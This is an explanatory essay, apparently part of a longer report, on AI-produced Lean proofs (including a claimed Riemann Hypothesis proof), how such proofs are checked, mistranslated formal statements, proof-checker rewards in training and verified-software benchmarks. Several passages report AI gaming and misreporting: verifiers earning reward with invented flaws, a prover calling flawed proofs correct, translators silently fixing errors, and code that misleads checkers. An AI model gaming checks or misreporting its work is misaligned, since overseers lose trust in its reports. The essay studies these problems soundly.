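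Four of the five main theorems concern the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences of numbers, such as those ending in 7. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that Sutherland's checks cover these theorems too, and that Alpöge didn't prove similar conjectures about many other L-functions. He has said he expects the method to extend further.

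AI settled the most famous open problem in mathematics despite the need for a machine-checkable proof. That doesn't mean Claude could have found the argument by working only in Lean. Alpöge's note presents the formalization as additional work by the two of them, so the ideas probably came first in prose and ordinary notation.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter versions, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The version meant to be readable has about 300,000 lines, and the one meant to be short has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. Both prove the same theorems as the original, and Rubinstein had finished checking the shorter one by 26 November.

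The original was therefore more than 200 times as long as it needed to be. Its length of 17 million lines is a very poor measure of how difficult the argument is, and the same could be true of other long AI-written proofs. Shortening it was fairly safe because Sernau's team could rerun Lean's checks to confirm that the proof was still correct, whereas a prose proof cut down this far would have to be refereed again.

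Turning the Lean proof into prose is taking longer. Rubinstein has been writing an exposition with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The version of 22 November has 265 pages, and several intermediate results still lack proofs that a mathematician could follow. Proofs are usually written in prose and then translated into Lean, but here the Lean proof was finished first. Until someone finishes the exposition, this problem counts as solved only in Lean under the classification used earlier to measure the gap.

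As of December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account of the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules dated from before AI. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean check meets none of these conditions by itself, although it should make acceptance easier.

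In early December, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentioned that a few leading mathematicians were starting to understand the proof.

### Masullo's 940 pages

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a different proposed proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that Vakil posted it about a year earlier than planned, and that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months.

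About eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people had told him about problems in the argument that they had found with the help of AI models. A day after the release of Alpöge's proof, the Lean community had certified 17 million lines as correct. Nobody could give a similar verdict on Masullo's 940 pages, though they were far easier to read.

This compares a finished proof with an unfinished one, so we can't infer from it how often prose proofs fail. The gaps may be repairable, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself considered the draft far from ready. In Lean, each gap would have appeared as a `sorry` or an error, so he would have known exactly what remained. But to get that far, he would also have had to formalize a great deal of number theory, a hopeless task for one person without AI.

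AI models evidently helped readers find problems in the prose quickly. If the models had found none, that would not have shown that the draft was correct, because a model can overlook a mistake.

### Tao's ordering

Alpöge had two other results that day, both on blow-ups in fluids without the outside force used in his September work with Buckmaster. Understanding AI calls the Navier–Stokes one stronger than OpenAI's result. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists all three by how well people had digested them so far, starting with the most digested:

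| Result | Prose proof on 20 November | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Written for people to read | Yes |
| Blow-up for Navier–Stokes, by Alpöge and Buckmaster | Strategy clear, but needs proper writing up | Yes |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, by Alpöge | None | Yes |

The Navier–Stokes proof uses an approach that experts had thought might work. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to construct an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. A specialist can see what the paper is trying to do, even where the writing is poor. Tao could give only a first impression of the Riemann Hypothesis proof, which was that it seemed to draw on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program (a network of conjectures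 and theorems linking number theory to symmetry).

All three results came with Lean proofs, and they differed mainly in how much work people had done on the prose. Alpöge and his collaborators could have released all three that day under a rule that required Lean proofs, but a rule that required readable proofs would have held back the Riemann Hypothesis result, and perhaps the Navier–Stokes result as well.

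## What a passed check leaves open

When the kernel accepts a proof, it verifies only the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem in the accompanying paper or press release. Eight days before Alpöge released his proof, Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for Alpöge's code in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

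### Buzzard's four questions

| Question | Who or what answers it | Answer for the Riemann Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the prose one? | People who know Lean and the field | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition |
| Does the code compile? | Anyone with a large enough computer | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | A program called Comparator | Comparator and a second tool both confirmed it |
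| Does the proof rely on a kernel bug? | Several independent kernels | Lean's own kernel and several others accepted it |

Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a bigger machine. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because Lean code can do things like delete files while it compiles.

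The third question arises because Lean lets authors change how it interprets their code. A line that looks exactly like a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis could mean something much easier to prove if an earlier file has redefined one of its symbols. Lean's manual recommends the tool Comparator for high-stakes proofs from untrusted sources, and puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones.

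To use Comparator, a person first writes the theorem statement in a separate "challenge" file. The program compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data, which can't run code. Then it checks that the proved statement matches the one in the challenge file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Users can add a second, independent kernel, according to Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package site.

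A proof's author could also tamper with the library that the challenge file imports. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in its check matched the official ones byte for byte.

People and AI models have found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche under Joachim Breitner's supervision. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

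That leaves the first question as the main worry, since no kernel or comparison tool can answer it.

### A theorem that says too little

Suppose someone asks a model to formalize Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. One way to put it is that for every number n, there is a prime p greater than n. This version has one wrong symbol:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem infinitely_many_primes (n : ℕ) :
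    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p := by
  use 0
  intro h
  omega
```

The statement should require that n < p *and* p is prime, which needs the symbol `∧`. With the arrow, it means that there is some p for which, *if* n < p, then p is prime. An if-then claim is true whenever its first part is false, so the proof sets p = 0, which is never greater than n. The last two lines derive a contradiction from n < 0.

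The same proof would work if "prime" were any other property, so the theorem establishes nothing about primes. Yet the code compiles, has no `sorry` and passes every kernel. Comparator would accept it too if the challenge file had the same arrow, because it only compares one formal statement with another.

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Mathesis*, give an example in which a formal translation of a school problem lists the conclusion among the assumptions. The theorem can then be proved, but the proof doesn't solve the original problem.

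Mistakes that make a statement too strong are less dangerous, because the statement usually becomes false and nobody can prove it. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, any attempt to prove it will fail, and the failure may help someone find the mistake.

A wrong arrow is much harder to spot when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines to know what Axiom's system proved. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system could prove it. This is reasonable,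 since a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false.

Sometimes the Lean code states a different theorem from the paper's main result. Buzzard says that about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who counted files would have overestimated how many main results Lean had checked.

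### How often formal statements are wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could translate 227 university-level statements into Lean without changing their meaning. The agent's translations compiled 87.2% of the time, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% of all translations as faithful. People reviewed the rejected translations and confirmed that real errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these figures. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled misstated the original.

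Newer models do better. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own single-attempt translations. The remaining 17% of the newer models' translations probably include some that didn't compile and some that the judge wrongly rejected, so these models may mistranslate well under 17% of the time.

Experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized 50 theorems and reviewed the results. AI models then audited the formalizations and found errors in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Nobody has found another error since the dataset's release.

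miniF2F, the benchmark behind many of the Lean scores in earlier sections, has the same problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that about 40% of the benchmark's formal statements contain errors and that most of the problems were easier than intended. Liu, Yin and colleagues corrected only about 15 errors when they rewrote part of miniF2F, so people disagree about what counts as an error.

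AI audits helped with the *Annals* theorems, but they miss some unfaithful statements. The auditing system in *Fyan* (2026) accepted 46 such statements in a test set of 300. In all 46 cases, the model had identified a difference between the two versions but classed it as harmless.

A more reliable test is to prove things about the formal statement. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) checks whether the statement implies, and follows from, a set of related theorems that someone has to prepare first. Its verdicts agreed with those of experts 98.8% of the time. Maier reports that volunteers did something similar with Alpöge's proof, combining it with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. A formal statement that was too weak would have been very unlikely to imply the inequality.

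### A wrong proof can become a right one

None of Buzzard's questions is about whether the Lean proof follows the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a Lean check of an AI translation may give no information about the prose proof. The model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement. If the prose argument is wrong, the model has to find a different one to succeed.

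They tried this with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would have concluded that the original proof was correct.

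*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time, found the same effect in a larger test. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). The system was instructed to preserve students' mistakes, but it often fixed them because the Lean wouldn't compile otherwise. *FaithformBench* (2026) proposes a way to measure this effect on a larger scale, by breaking valid steps and testing whether the broken steps become provable after translation.

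Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. In one lemma, the paper claims that bounding the first m derivatives of one function requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem requires bounds on m + 5, so it is weaker. The other is in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

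These mismatches don't threaten the main result. The functions in the lemma are smooth, so the extra derivative is always available, and the Lean proof still establishes the final theorem. But only the prose argument supports the paper's sharper estimate. Bastounis and colleagues say they aren't claiming the prose proof is wrong. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

They also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution in the natural numbers, then states a simple identity about that number. If the equation is x + y = n, it always has a solution (x = n and y = 0), so no such number exists. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the translation still compiles and the identity is easy to prove.

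A faithful translator would have to refuse such a sentence. The theorem is that no algorithm can always determine whether the number exists for equations with nine or more unknowns. This holds even if the algorithm is given a way to determine whether any computer program eventually stops, which no algorithm can do in general.

The theorem rules out a translator guaranteed to handle every possible text correctly, but mathematicians can't meet that standard either. Authors normally prove that the things they define exist, and where they haven't, a translator can leave a `sorry`. The measured error rates are a much better guide than the theorem to how translators do on ordinary papers.

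Even if the Navier–Stokes paper contained a serious mistake, the Lean proof would still establish its own statement, as Bastounis and colleagues accept. Torres points out that the Riemann Hypothesis proof avoids the problem because there was no written proof for it to differ from. The problem will return as people write one, because translating Lean into prose can also introduce mistakes, and the kernel can't check the prose.

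### A proof that nobody can explain

According to Maier, nobody could explain the whole Riemann Hypothesis proof in late November. For some purposes, this doesn't matter. For example, the thousands of published results that assume the hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

Mathematicians also wanted a proof because they hoped its ideas would solve other problems, and they can't easily get those ideas from millions of lines of uncommented code. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medallists, which calls solving problems only a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". They also worry that people might accept a wrong explanation of the proof because Lean had checked the theorem. That could be worse than having no explanation, since others would try to build on the mistake.

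The loss may be temporary, and it isn't entirely due to Lean. People can study and shorten a formal proof once they know it's correct, as Sernau's team and Rubinstein have begun to do. A prose proof can be unreadable too, and OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof may turn out to be an example. But a developer that wants to teach or extend the method still needs good prose.

### Scores and requirements

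Lean scores need correcting for mistranslated problems, just as prose scores need correcting for grader error. Suppose a system translates 100 problems into Lean and proves 80 of its own statements, but 10 of those 80 don't match the original problems. Its corrected Lean score is 70%. If its corrected prose score is 75%, the system appears to do 5 points better in Lean before the Lean correction, but it does 5 points worse after it. When a benchmark supplies the Lean statements, errors in them can raise or lower the score, because some make a problem too easy and others make it impossible to prove.

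A problem counts as converted even if its Lean proof uses a different argument from the prose proof, so a high conversion rate is poor evidence that the system's prose proofs were correct.

If a regulator required only that Lean code compile, `infinitely_many_primes` would pass. A better rule would require someone other than the developer to approve the challenge file, including any definitions that Mathlib lacks. Approval would take minutes for the Riemann Hypothesis. For the classification of finite simple groups, it would mean reading 5,600 lines, which is a lot of work but far less than refereeing the proof.

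The rule should also say that the approval covers only the formal theorem, not the paper published with it. The rule would still catch mistakes. Buzzard notes that three of the October papers released without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

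## Whether proof checking makes models better at mathematics

A developer would more easily accept a requirement for Lean proofs if working with a proof checker also made its models better at mathematics. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (December 2024), Yang, Poesia and colleagues argued that formal reasoning is "indispensable" for the next stage of AI mathematics, because proof assistants can verify reasoning and give automatic feedback. They used the same word in *Position* (2025), the version published at the ICML conference.

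A proof checker could help in three ways. In training, it can reward only correct proofs. The checker's error messages can guide revisions while a model works on a problem. Once Lean accepts a lemma, any number of agents can build on it without checking it again. Researchers have tested rewards and error messages fairly directly, with mixed results. The case for reusable lemmas rests mostly on arithmetic and a few large projects.

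### A reward that a wrong proof can't earn

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the grader is also a model, wrong proofs that look right can earn rewards too.

Suppose a model proves a hard problem correctly 10% of the time, and a grader accepts 20% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader rewards 95 of the 100 correct ones and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong proofs. On an easy problem that the model gets right 90% of the time, only about 2% of the rewards go to wrong proofs. An exact checker therefore matters most on hard problems, where correct proofs are rare.

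*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rewarded for correct final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept other invalid proofs as correct. Rewarding proofs that Lean accepts also has weaknesses. A model can earn the reward by proving a formal statement that mistranslates the original problem, and it gets no reward for a proof with one step missing.

Lean rewards clearly can produce strong Lean provers, as AlphaProof showed. It's less clear that they improve a model's mathematics outside Lean. Yuan and colleagues gave prose questions to successive versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5:

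| Version | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| After supervised training | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with Lean | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| The same, with tree search | 16.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

The direct-answer score rises at every stage, but this is weak evidence that formal training helps with prose questions. There were only 81 of these questions, and the reinforcement learning stage, which introduces the Lean reward, added just four correct answers. A difference that small could easily be chance. The last row also adds four, although it uses the same trained model as the row above and its tree search for Lean proofs has no obvious way to help with a prose question.

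The multiple-choice score fell by about 20 points after supervised training. These questions ask which theorem or method would be most useful, so the model may have lost some of its general knowledge of mathematics. It may also have become worse at following instructions, since an answer counted only if it gave the right letter in the required form. Goedel-Prover-SFT scored 21%, about the same as guessing randomly among five options.

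These are old models that trained heavily on Lean, and a large general-purpose model that learns from Lean and prose together might not lose anything. A fair test would be to train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with rewards from Lean and the other with rewards from a prose grader, and then have people grade the prose proofs each copy writes.

### What error messages can fix

The effect of error messages is easier to test because researchers can withhold them. Yuan and colleagues gave two general-purpose models a fixed number of attempts per problem. The models either made every attempt independently or worked in runs of up to three attempts, seeing Lean's error messages after each failure. With the messages, GPT-5.4's score rose from 9.1% to 13.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 5.0% to 7.5%, a relative increase of about half for each.

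The gains were uneven across subjects. GPT-5.4 went from solving one logic problem to four, and from three real analysis problems to six. Neither model improved in calculus, combinatorics, complex analysis, functional analysis or topology.

The proof checker's messages mostly helped with syntax and other local mistakes. After the models fixed those, their proofs tended to fail because a goal was still open or a theorem didn't apply. A model writing prose would not have made the syntax mistakes, so much of this gain only recovers part of what the model lost by having to write Lean.

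Revision did not consistently beat independent attempts in Klingner and colleagues' 32-attempt test, although they conclude that it "consistently outperforms" them. On miniCTX, where theorems depend on newly supplied definitions, seven of the 14 models did better with revision, two did the same and five did worse. Two of the seven were the Goedel provers, whose independent attempts were nearly identical, which made revision look better than it was. Without those two, revision raised scores by an average of 7.0 points on miniF2F and lowered them by an average of 2.8 on miniCTX.

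The test's design may explain some of the losses. Each time a model revised its proof, it was given only the latest version and the errors in it, so it could return to an approach that had already failed. Agentic provers that keep a record of earlier attempts should do better. The comparison also fixed the number of attempts rather than the cost, and revision cost slightly more, probably because its prompts were longer.

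Ravi and colleagues found a modest positive correlation between how often models ran Lean code and how many problems they solved. GPT-5 did fairly well with very few runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and solved only 4% of the problems. Better models may also be better at deciding when to run code, so the correlation doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

### Choosing among prose answers

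A developer could let its model work in prose and use Lean only to choose among the answers. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) tested this on problems with a definite answer. A solver listed eight candidate answers, starting with the one it was most confident in. Other models then wrote a Lean statement for each candidate, saying that the answer was correct, and a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried once to prove each statement.

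The table shows how often the system chose the right answer with Gemini 3 Pro as the solver. For the middle column, Lean only had to accept the statement as well-formed. For the last column, the system also needed a proof.

| Benchmark | Well-formed statement | Complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 31.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 11.9% |
| AMC problems | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 6.7% |

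The middle column provides little evidence about Lean's value as a judge, because between 83% and 94% of Gemini's candidates passed this check and the system then picked the one Gemini had ranked highest. The study's main comparison is with a more resource-intensive way of writing the Lean statements, so it doesn't show whether the system did better than taking Gemini's first answer.

Requiring a proof made the results far worse because the prover could prove the right answer only 31% of the time on MATH-500 and about 15% of the time on the AMC problems. It also proved about 7% of the wrong candidates, because translation had turned some of them into true statements. With up to seven wrong candidates per problem, that would be roughly one proved wrong answer for every two problems.

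A current agentic prover would surely prove many more of the right answers. But it would also prove more of the wrong answers that were mistranslated, so better proving alone wouldn't make the selection reliable.

### Lemmas that nobody has to recheck

Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each relying on the one before, and each step is right with probability 0.99. If the mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the proof, the whole proof is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The table shows how quickly the chance of a correct proof falls as proofs get longer:

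| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If Lean checks each step before work on the next begins, a mistake means retrying that step but doesn't affect later ones. If 99% of attempts at a step succeed, finishing 100 steps takes about 101 attempts on average. If half succeed, it takes about 200. Without checking, a 100-step proof with a 50% chance of success at each step would almost never be right.

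This benefit should be small in contests, where proofs are short, and large in research. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 29,511 theorems. If a team of agents had proved them in prose, with a 99.99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of no mistakes would be about 5%.

The calculation is too pessimistic about prose, because mathematicians can repair many mistakes and reviewers catch some before anyone builds on them. If reviewers find and fix nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the 100-step proof is right 90% of the time. But an agent that wants to use a prose lemma has to trust the reviewer or check the lemma again. With thousands of agents, trusting reviewers is risky and rechecking takes a lot of compute.

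The experimental evidence is much weaker than the argument. The Fermat agents relied on one another's theorems through Prove2Me, but nobody had the same agents try the project with prose lemmas. LEAP solved more problems when its plans shared lemmas, but Lean checked the lemmas both with and without sharing, so the test measured the value of sharing rather than checking. Most of the proofs that agents find on benchmarks are too short to test whether checking lemmas helps.

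OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is evidence against the view that proof checking makes models better at mathematics. Thousands of agents could apparently coordinate a very long argument without formalizing all of it first, though they may have checked some lemmas in Lean during the search.

### Prose models that check their own proofs

A developer can also train a model to do the checking, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. Experts graded a sample of AI-written prose proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek then trained a verifier to predict these grades and list each proof's problems.

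The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a proof the right grade for the wrong reason. For example, if a proof failed because of a mistake in its last step, the verifier could report a nonexistent mistake in the first step. So Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems were real. Using its judgments in training raised the average quality score of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1. These scores came from the meta-verifier itself, so they aren't independent evidence of improvement.

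The model that wrote the proofs also had a bad habit. When it had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment

A model scores 0 if it writes a fatally flawed proof and calls it perfect, 0.24 if it writes such a proof but correctly explains why it fails, and 1 if it writes a correct proof and assesses it accurately. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

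As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier check each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any problems it found. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic grades replaced human ones. A learned verifier can thus do much of what Lean does in training, though it needs expert grades to get started.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 began with 64 proofs and checked each of them 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the final proofs:

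| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

The two 2024 contests were about a year old, so the model may have seen solutions to them in training. At IMO 2025, it solved the same five problems as Harmonic's Lean prover, Aristotle.

Systems from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA that write proofs in prose have also reached gold level. All of these models may have seen some Lean in training, so their scores don't show that a developer can leave Lean out altogether.

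### Where learned verifiers fail

DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved 20 problems in the three contests, and each had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This record is good but covers only 24 contest problems. NVIDIA's graders gave Nemotron too many points on the two hardest problems it attempted at IMO 2026, and developers need reliable grading most on hard problems.

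Running a verifier many times catches mistakes that it sometimes misses, but not those it always misses. Different models can also miss the same mistakes. Grayzel's three graders all accepted the same wrong proof 7% of the time, about 14 times the 0.5% expected if their errors had been independent. Sixty-four checks by a single model probably share even more errors.

### How the 2024 position has held up

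Yang and colleagues called formal reasoning indispensable when AlphaProof had produced the best AI result at an IMO. Seven months later, models that write proofs in prose reached gold level, so formal reasoning has not proved indispensable at contest level. DeepSeekMath-V2 then showed how to train such a model with a learned verifier.

The case for proof checking looks stronger in research. People could accept the Riemann Hypothesis proof within a day because Lean had checked it, and they don't trust any prose verifier that much. But this doesn't show that Lean helped Claude find the argument.

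Yang (2024), in a forum post also titled *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, expected systems that combine formal and informal methods to play an important role. That prediction has held up well, but so far most of the measured benefit comes from using informal reasoning to help produce Lean proofs. Numina-Lean-Agent proved far more Putnam problems with its informal prover than without it, whereas the tests of Lean training found no clear improvement in informal reasoning. Shao and colleagues also expect better informal reasoning to help formal provers.

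## Formally verified software as a comparison

Software is the field closest to mathematics where formal checking works, because a claim about a program can be a theorem. AI progress on verified software since 2025 has closely resembled progress on Lean mathematics. Models that did badly when they wrote proofs without running the checker did far better once they could run it and revise. The harder part in software is stating what the program should do.

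### A sorting function that doesn't sort

A formally verified program has three parts. The specification states the conditions the output must satisfy for every permitted input. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof shows that the implementation meets the specification on every permitted input, whereas tests cover only the inputs tried.

All three fit in a few lines of Lean:

```lean
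import Mathlib

-- Implementation
def badSort (_xs : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

-- Specification: no number is larger than a later one
def InOrder (ys : List ℕ) : Prop := List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ys

-- Proof
theorem badSort_correct (xs : List ℕ) : InOrder (badSort xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

`badSort` ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so the function meets the specification and Lean accepts the proof. The specification should also have required the output to keep the input's elements.

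The author needs to say that the output is a rearrangement of the input, which is `List.Perm (badSort xs) xs` in Lean. Nobody can prove this for `badSort`, since the statement is false for the list `[1]`. Requiring only that the output have the same length as the input wouldn't be enough, because the function could return a list of zeros.

A precondition is a condition on the input, and a postcondition is a condition on the output. `InOrder` and the missing requirement are both postconditions.

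### Benchmarks in 2025

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models usually had five tries at each task and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

The tasks were in three languages. In Dafny and Verus (which is used for Rust programs), an automatic solver does most of the proof, and the model only has to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself.

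| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The tasks differ somewhat between languages, but the solver surely explains part of Dafny's lead. Bursuc and colleagues attribute Lean's low score mostly to models having been trained on a lot of Lean mathematics but little Lean code.

Two smaller Lean benchmarks also test whether a model can write the specification. One of them, *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), has 189 programming tasks. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6%, a correct specification for 52.3% and a proof for 4.9%.

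CLEVER, also from 2025, has 161 tasks. For each, a model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a human-written one, then write a program and prove it correct. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the best systems in the original tests completed one task.

### The same tasks with and without verification

The most direct comparison with ordinary programming comes from Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*. They took 1,006 problems from programming contests and tested ten models on ordinary Rust code, specifications and Verus proofs, with one attempt at each. These are four of the models:

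| Model | Ordinary code | Specification | Proof for supplied code and specification | All three from a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored about 91 percentage points lower when it had to formally verify its code. The comparison slightly favours ordinary code, which only had to pass tests (an average of 246 per problem). A program with a rare bug could still pass, much as a model can reach the right final answer without a valid proof. But undetected bugs can't explain much of a 91-point difference.

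Formal specifications also made the models worse at programming. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for only 84.5% of the problems when its prompt included the specification as well as the description. Models often copied types that exist only in Verus specifications into the running code, where they cause errors even if the algorithm is right. DeepSeek-R1 may have similarly become worse at algebra when it had to write Lean.

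### What feedback changed

GPT-5.5 received no feedback when it scored 13.8% for proofs. On a sample of 200 problems, its score rose from 14.5% to 48.5% when it could revise a proof ten times using the error messages. Ten separate attempts raised it to only 20.5%.

Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, found an even larger effect on 423 of the Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under roughly the original conditions, with reasoning off. With reasoning on, a memory of its earlier attempts and a search tool for Mathlib, it solved 60.3% using ten model calls per task and 95.0% using 50. The ten-call run cost about 15 cents per task at list prices, assuming ideal reuse of text the model had already read.

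In October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* reported a complete set of proofs for an earlier, 1,007-problem version of VeriContest. The maker of the verifier translated the specifications and programs into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, though the agents could run Lean freely on drafts before submitting.

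Lean can't confirm that the translated program behaves like the original Rust. The company ran 105 of the translations on 19,555 test cases and found no differences, which is good evidence but not a proof.

The improvement isn't specific to Lean. The company also gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, and the model proved 49 of them in Verus within ten rounds of revision. Published Verus proofs may have helped, but the model couldn't have recalled Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems because none existed.

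These agents started with finished programs and expert-reviewed specifications. Starting from only a description is much harder. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 687 VeriContest problems from LeetCode, using seven cooperating agents that all ran Claude Opus 4.7. Only 7.8% of their attempts succeeded. Opus 5.5 would probably do much better, but its perfect score on supplied programs doesn't show by how much.

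### Verified against the wrong specification

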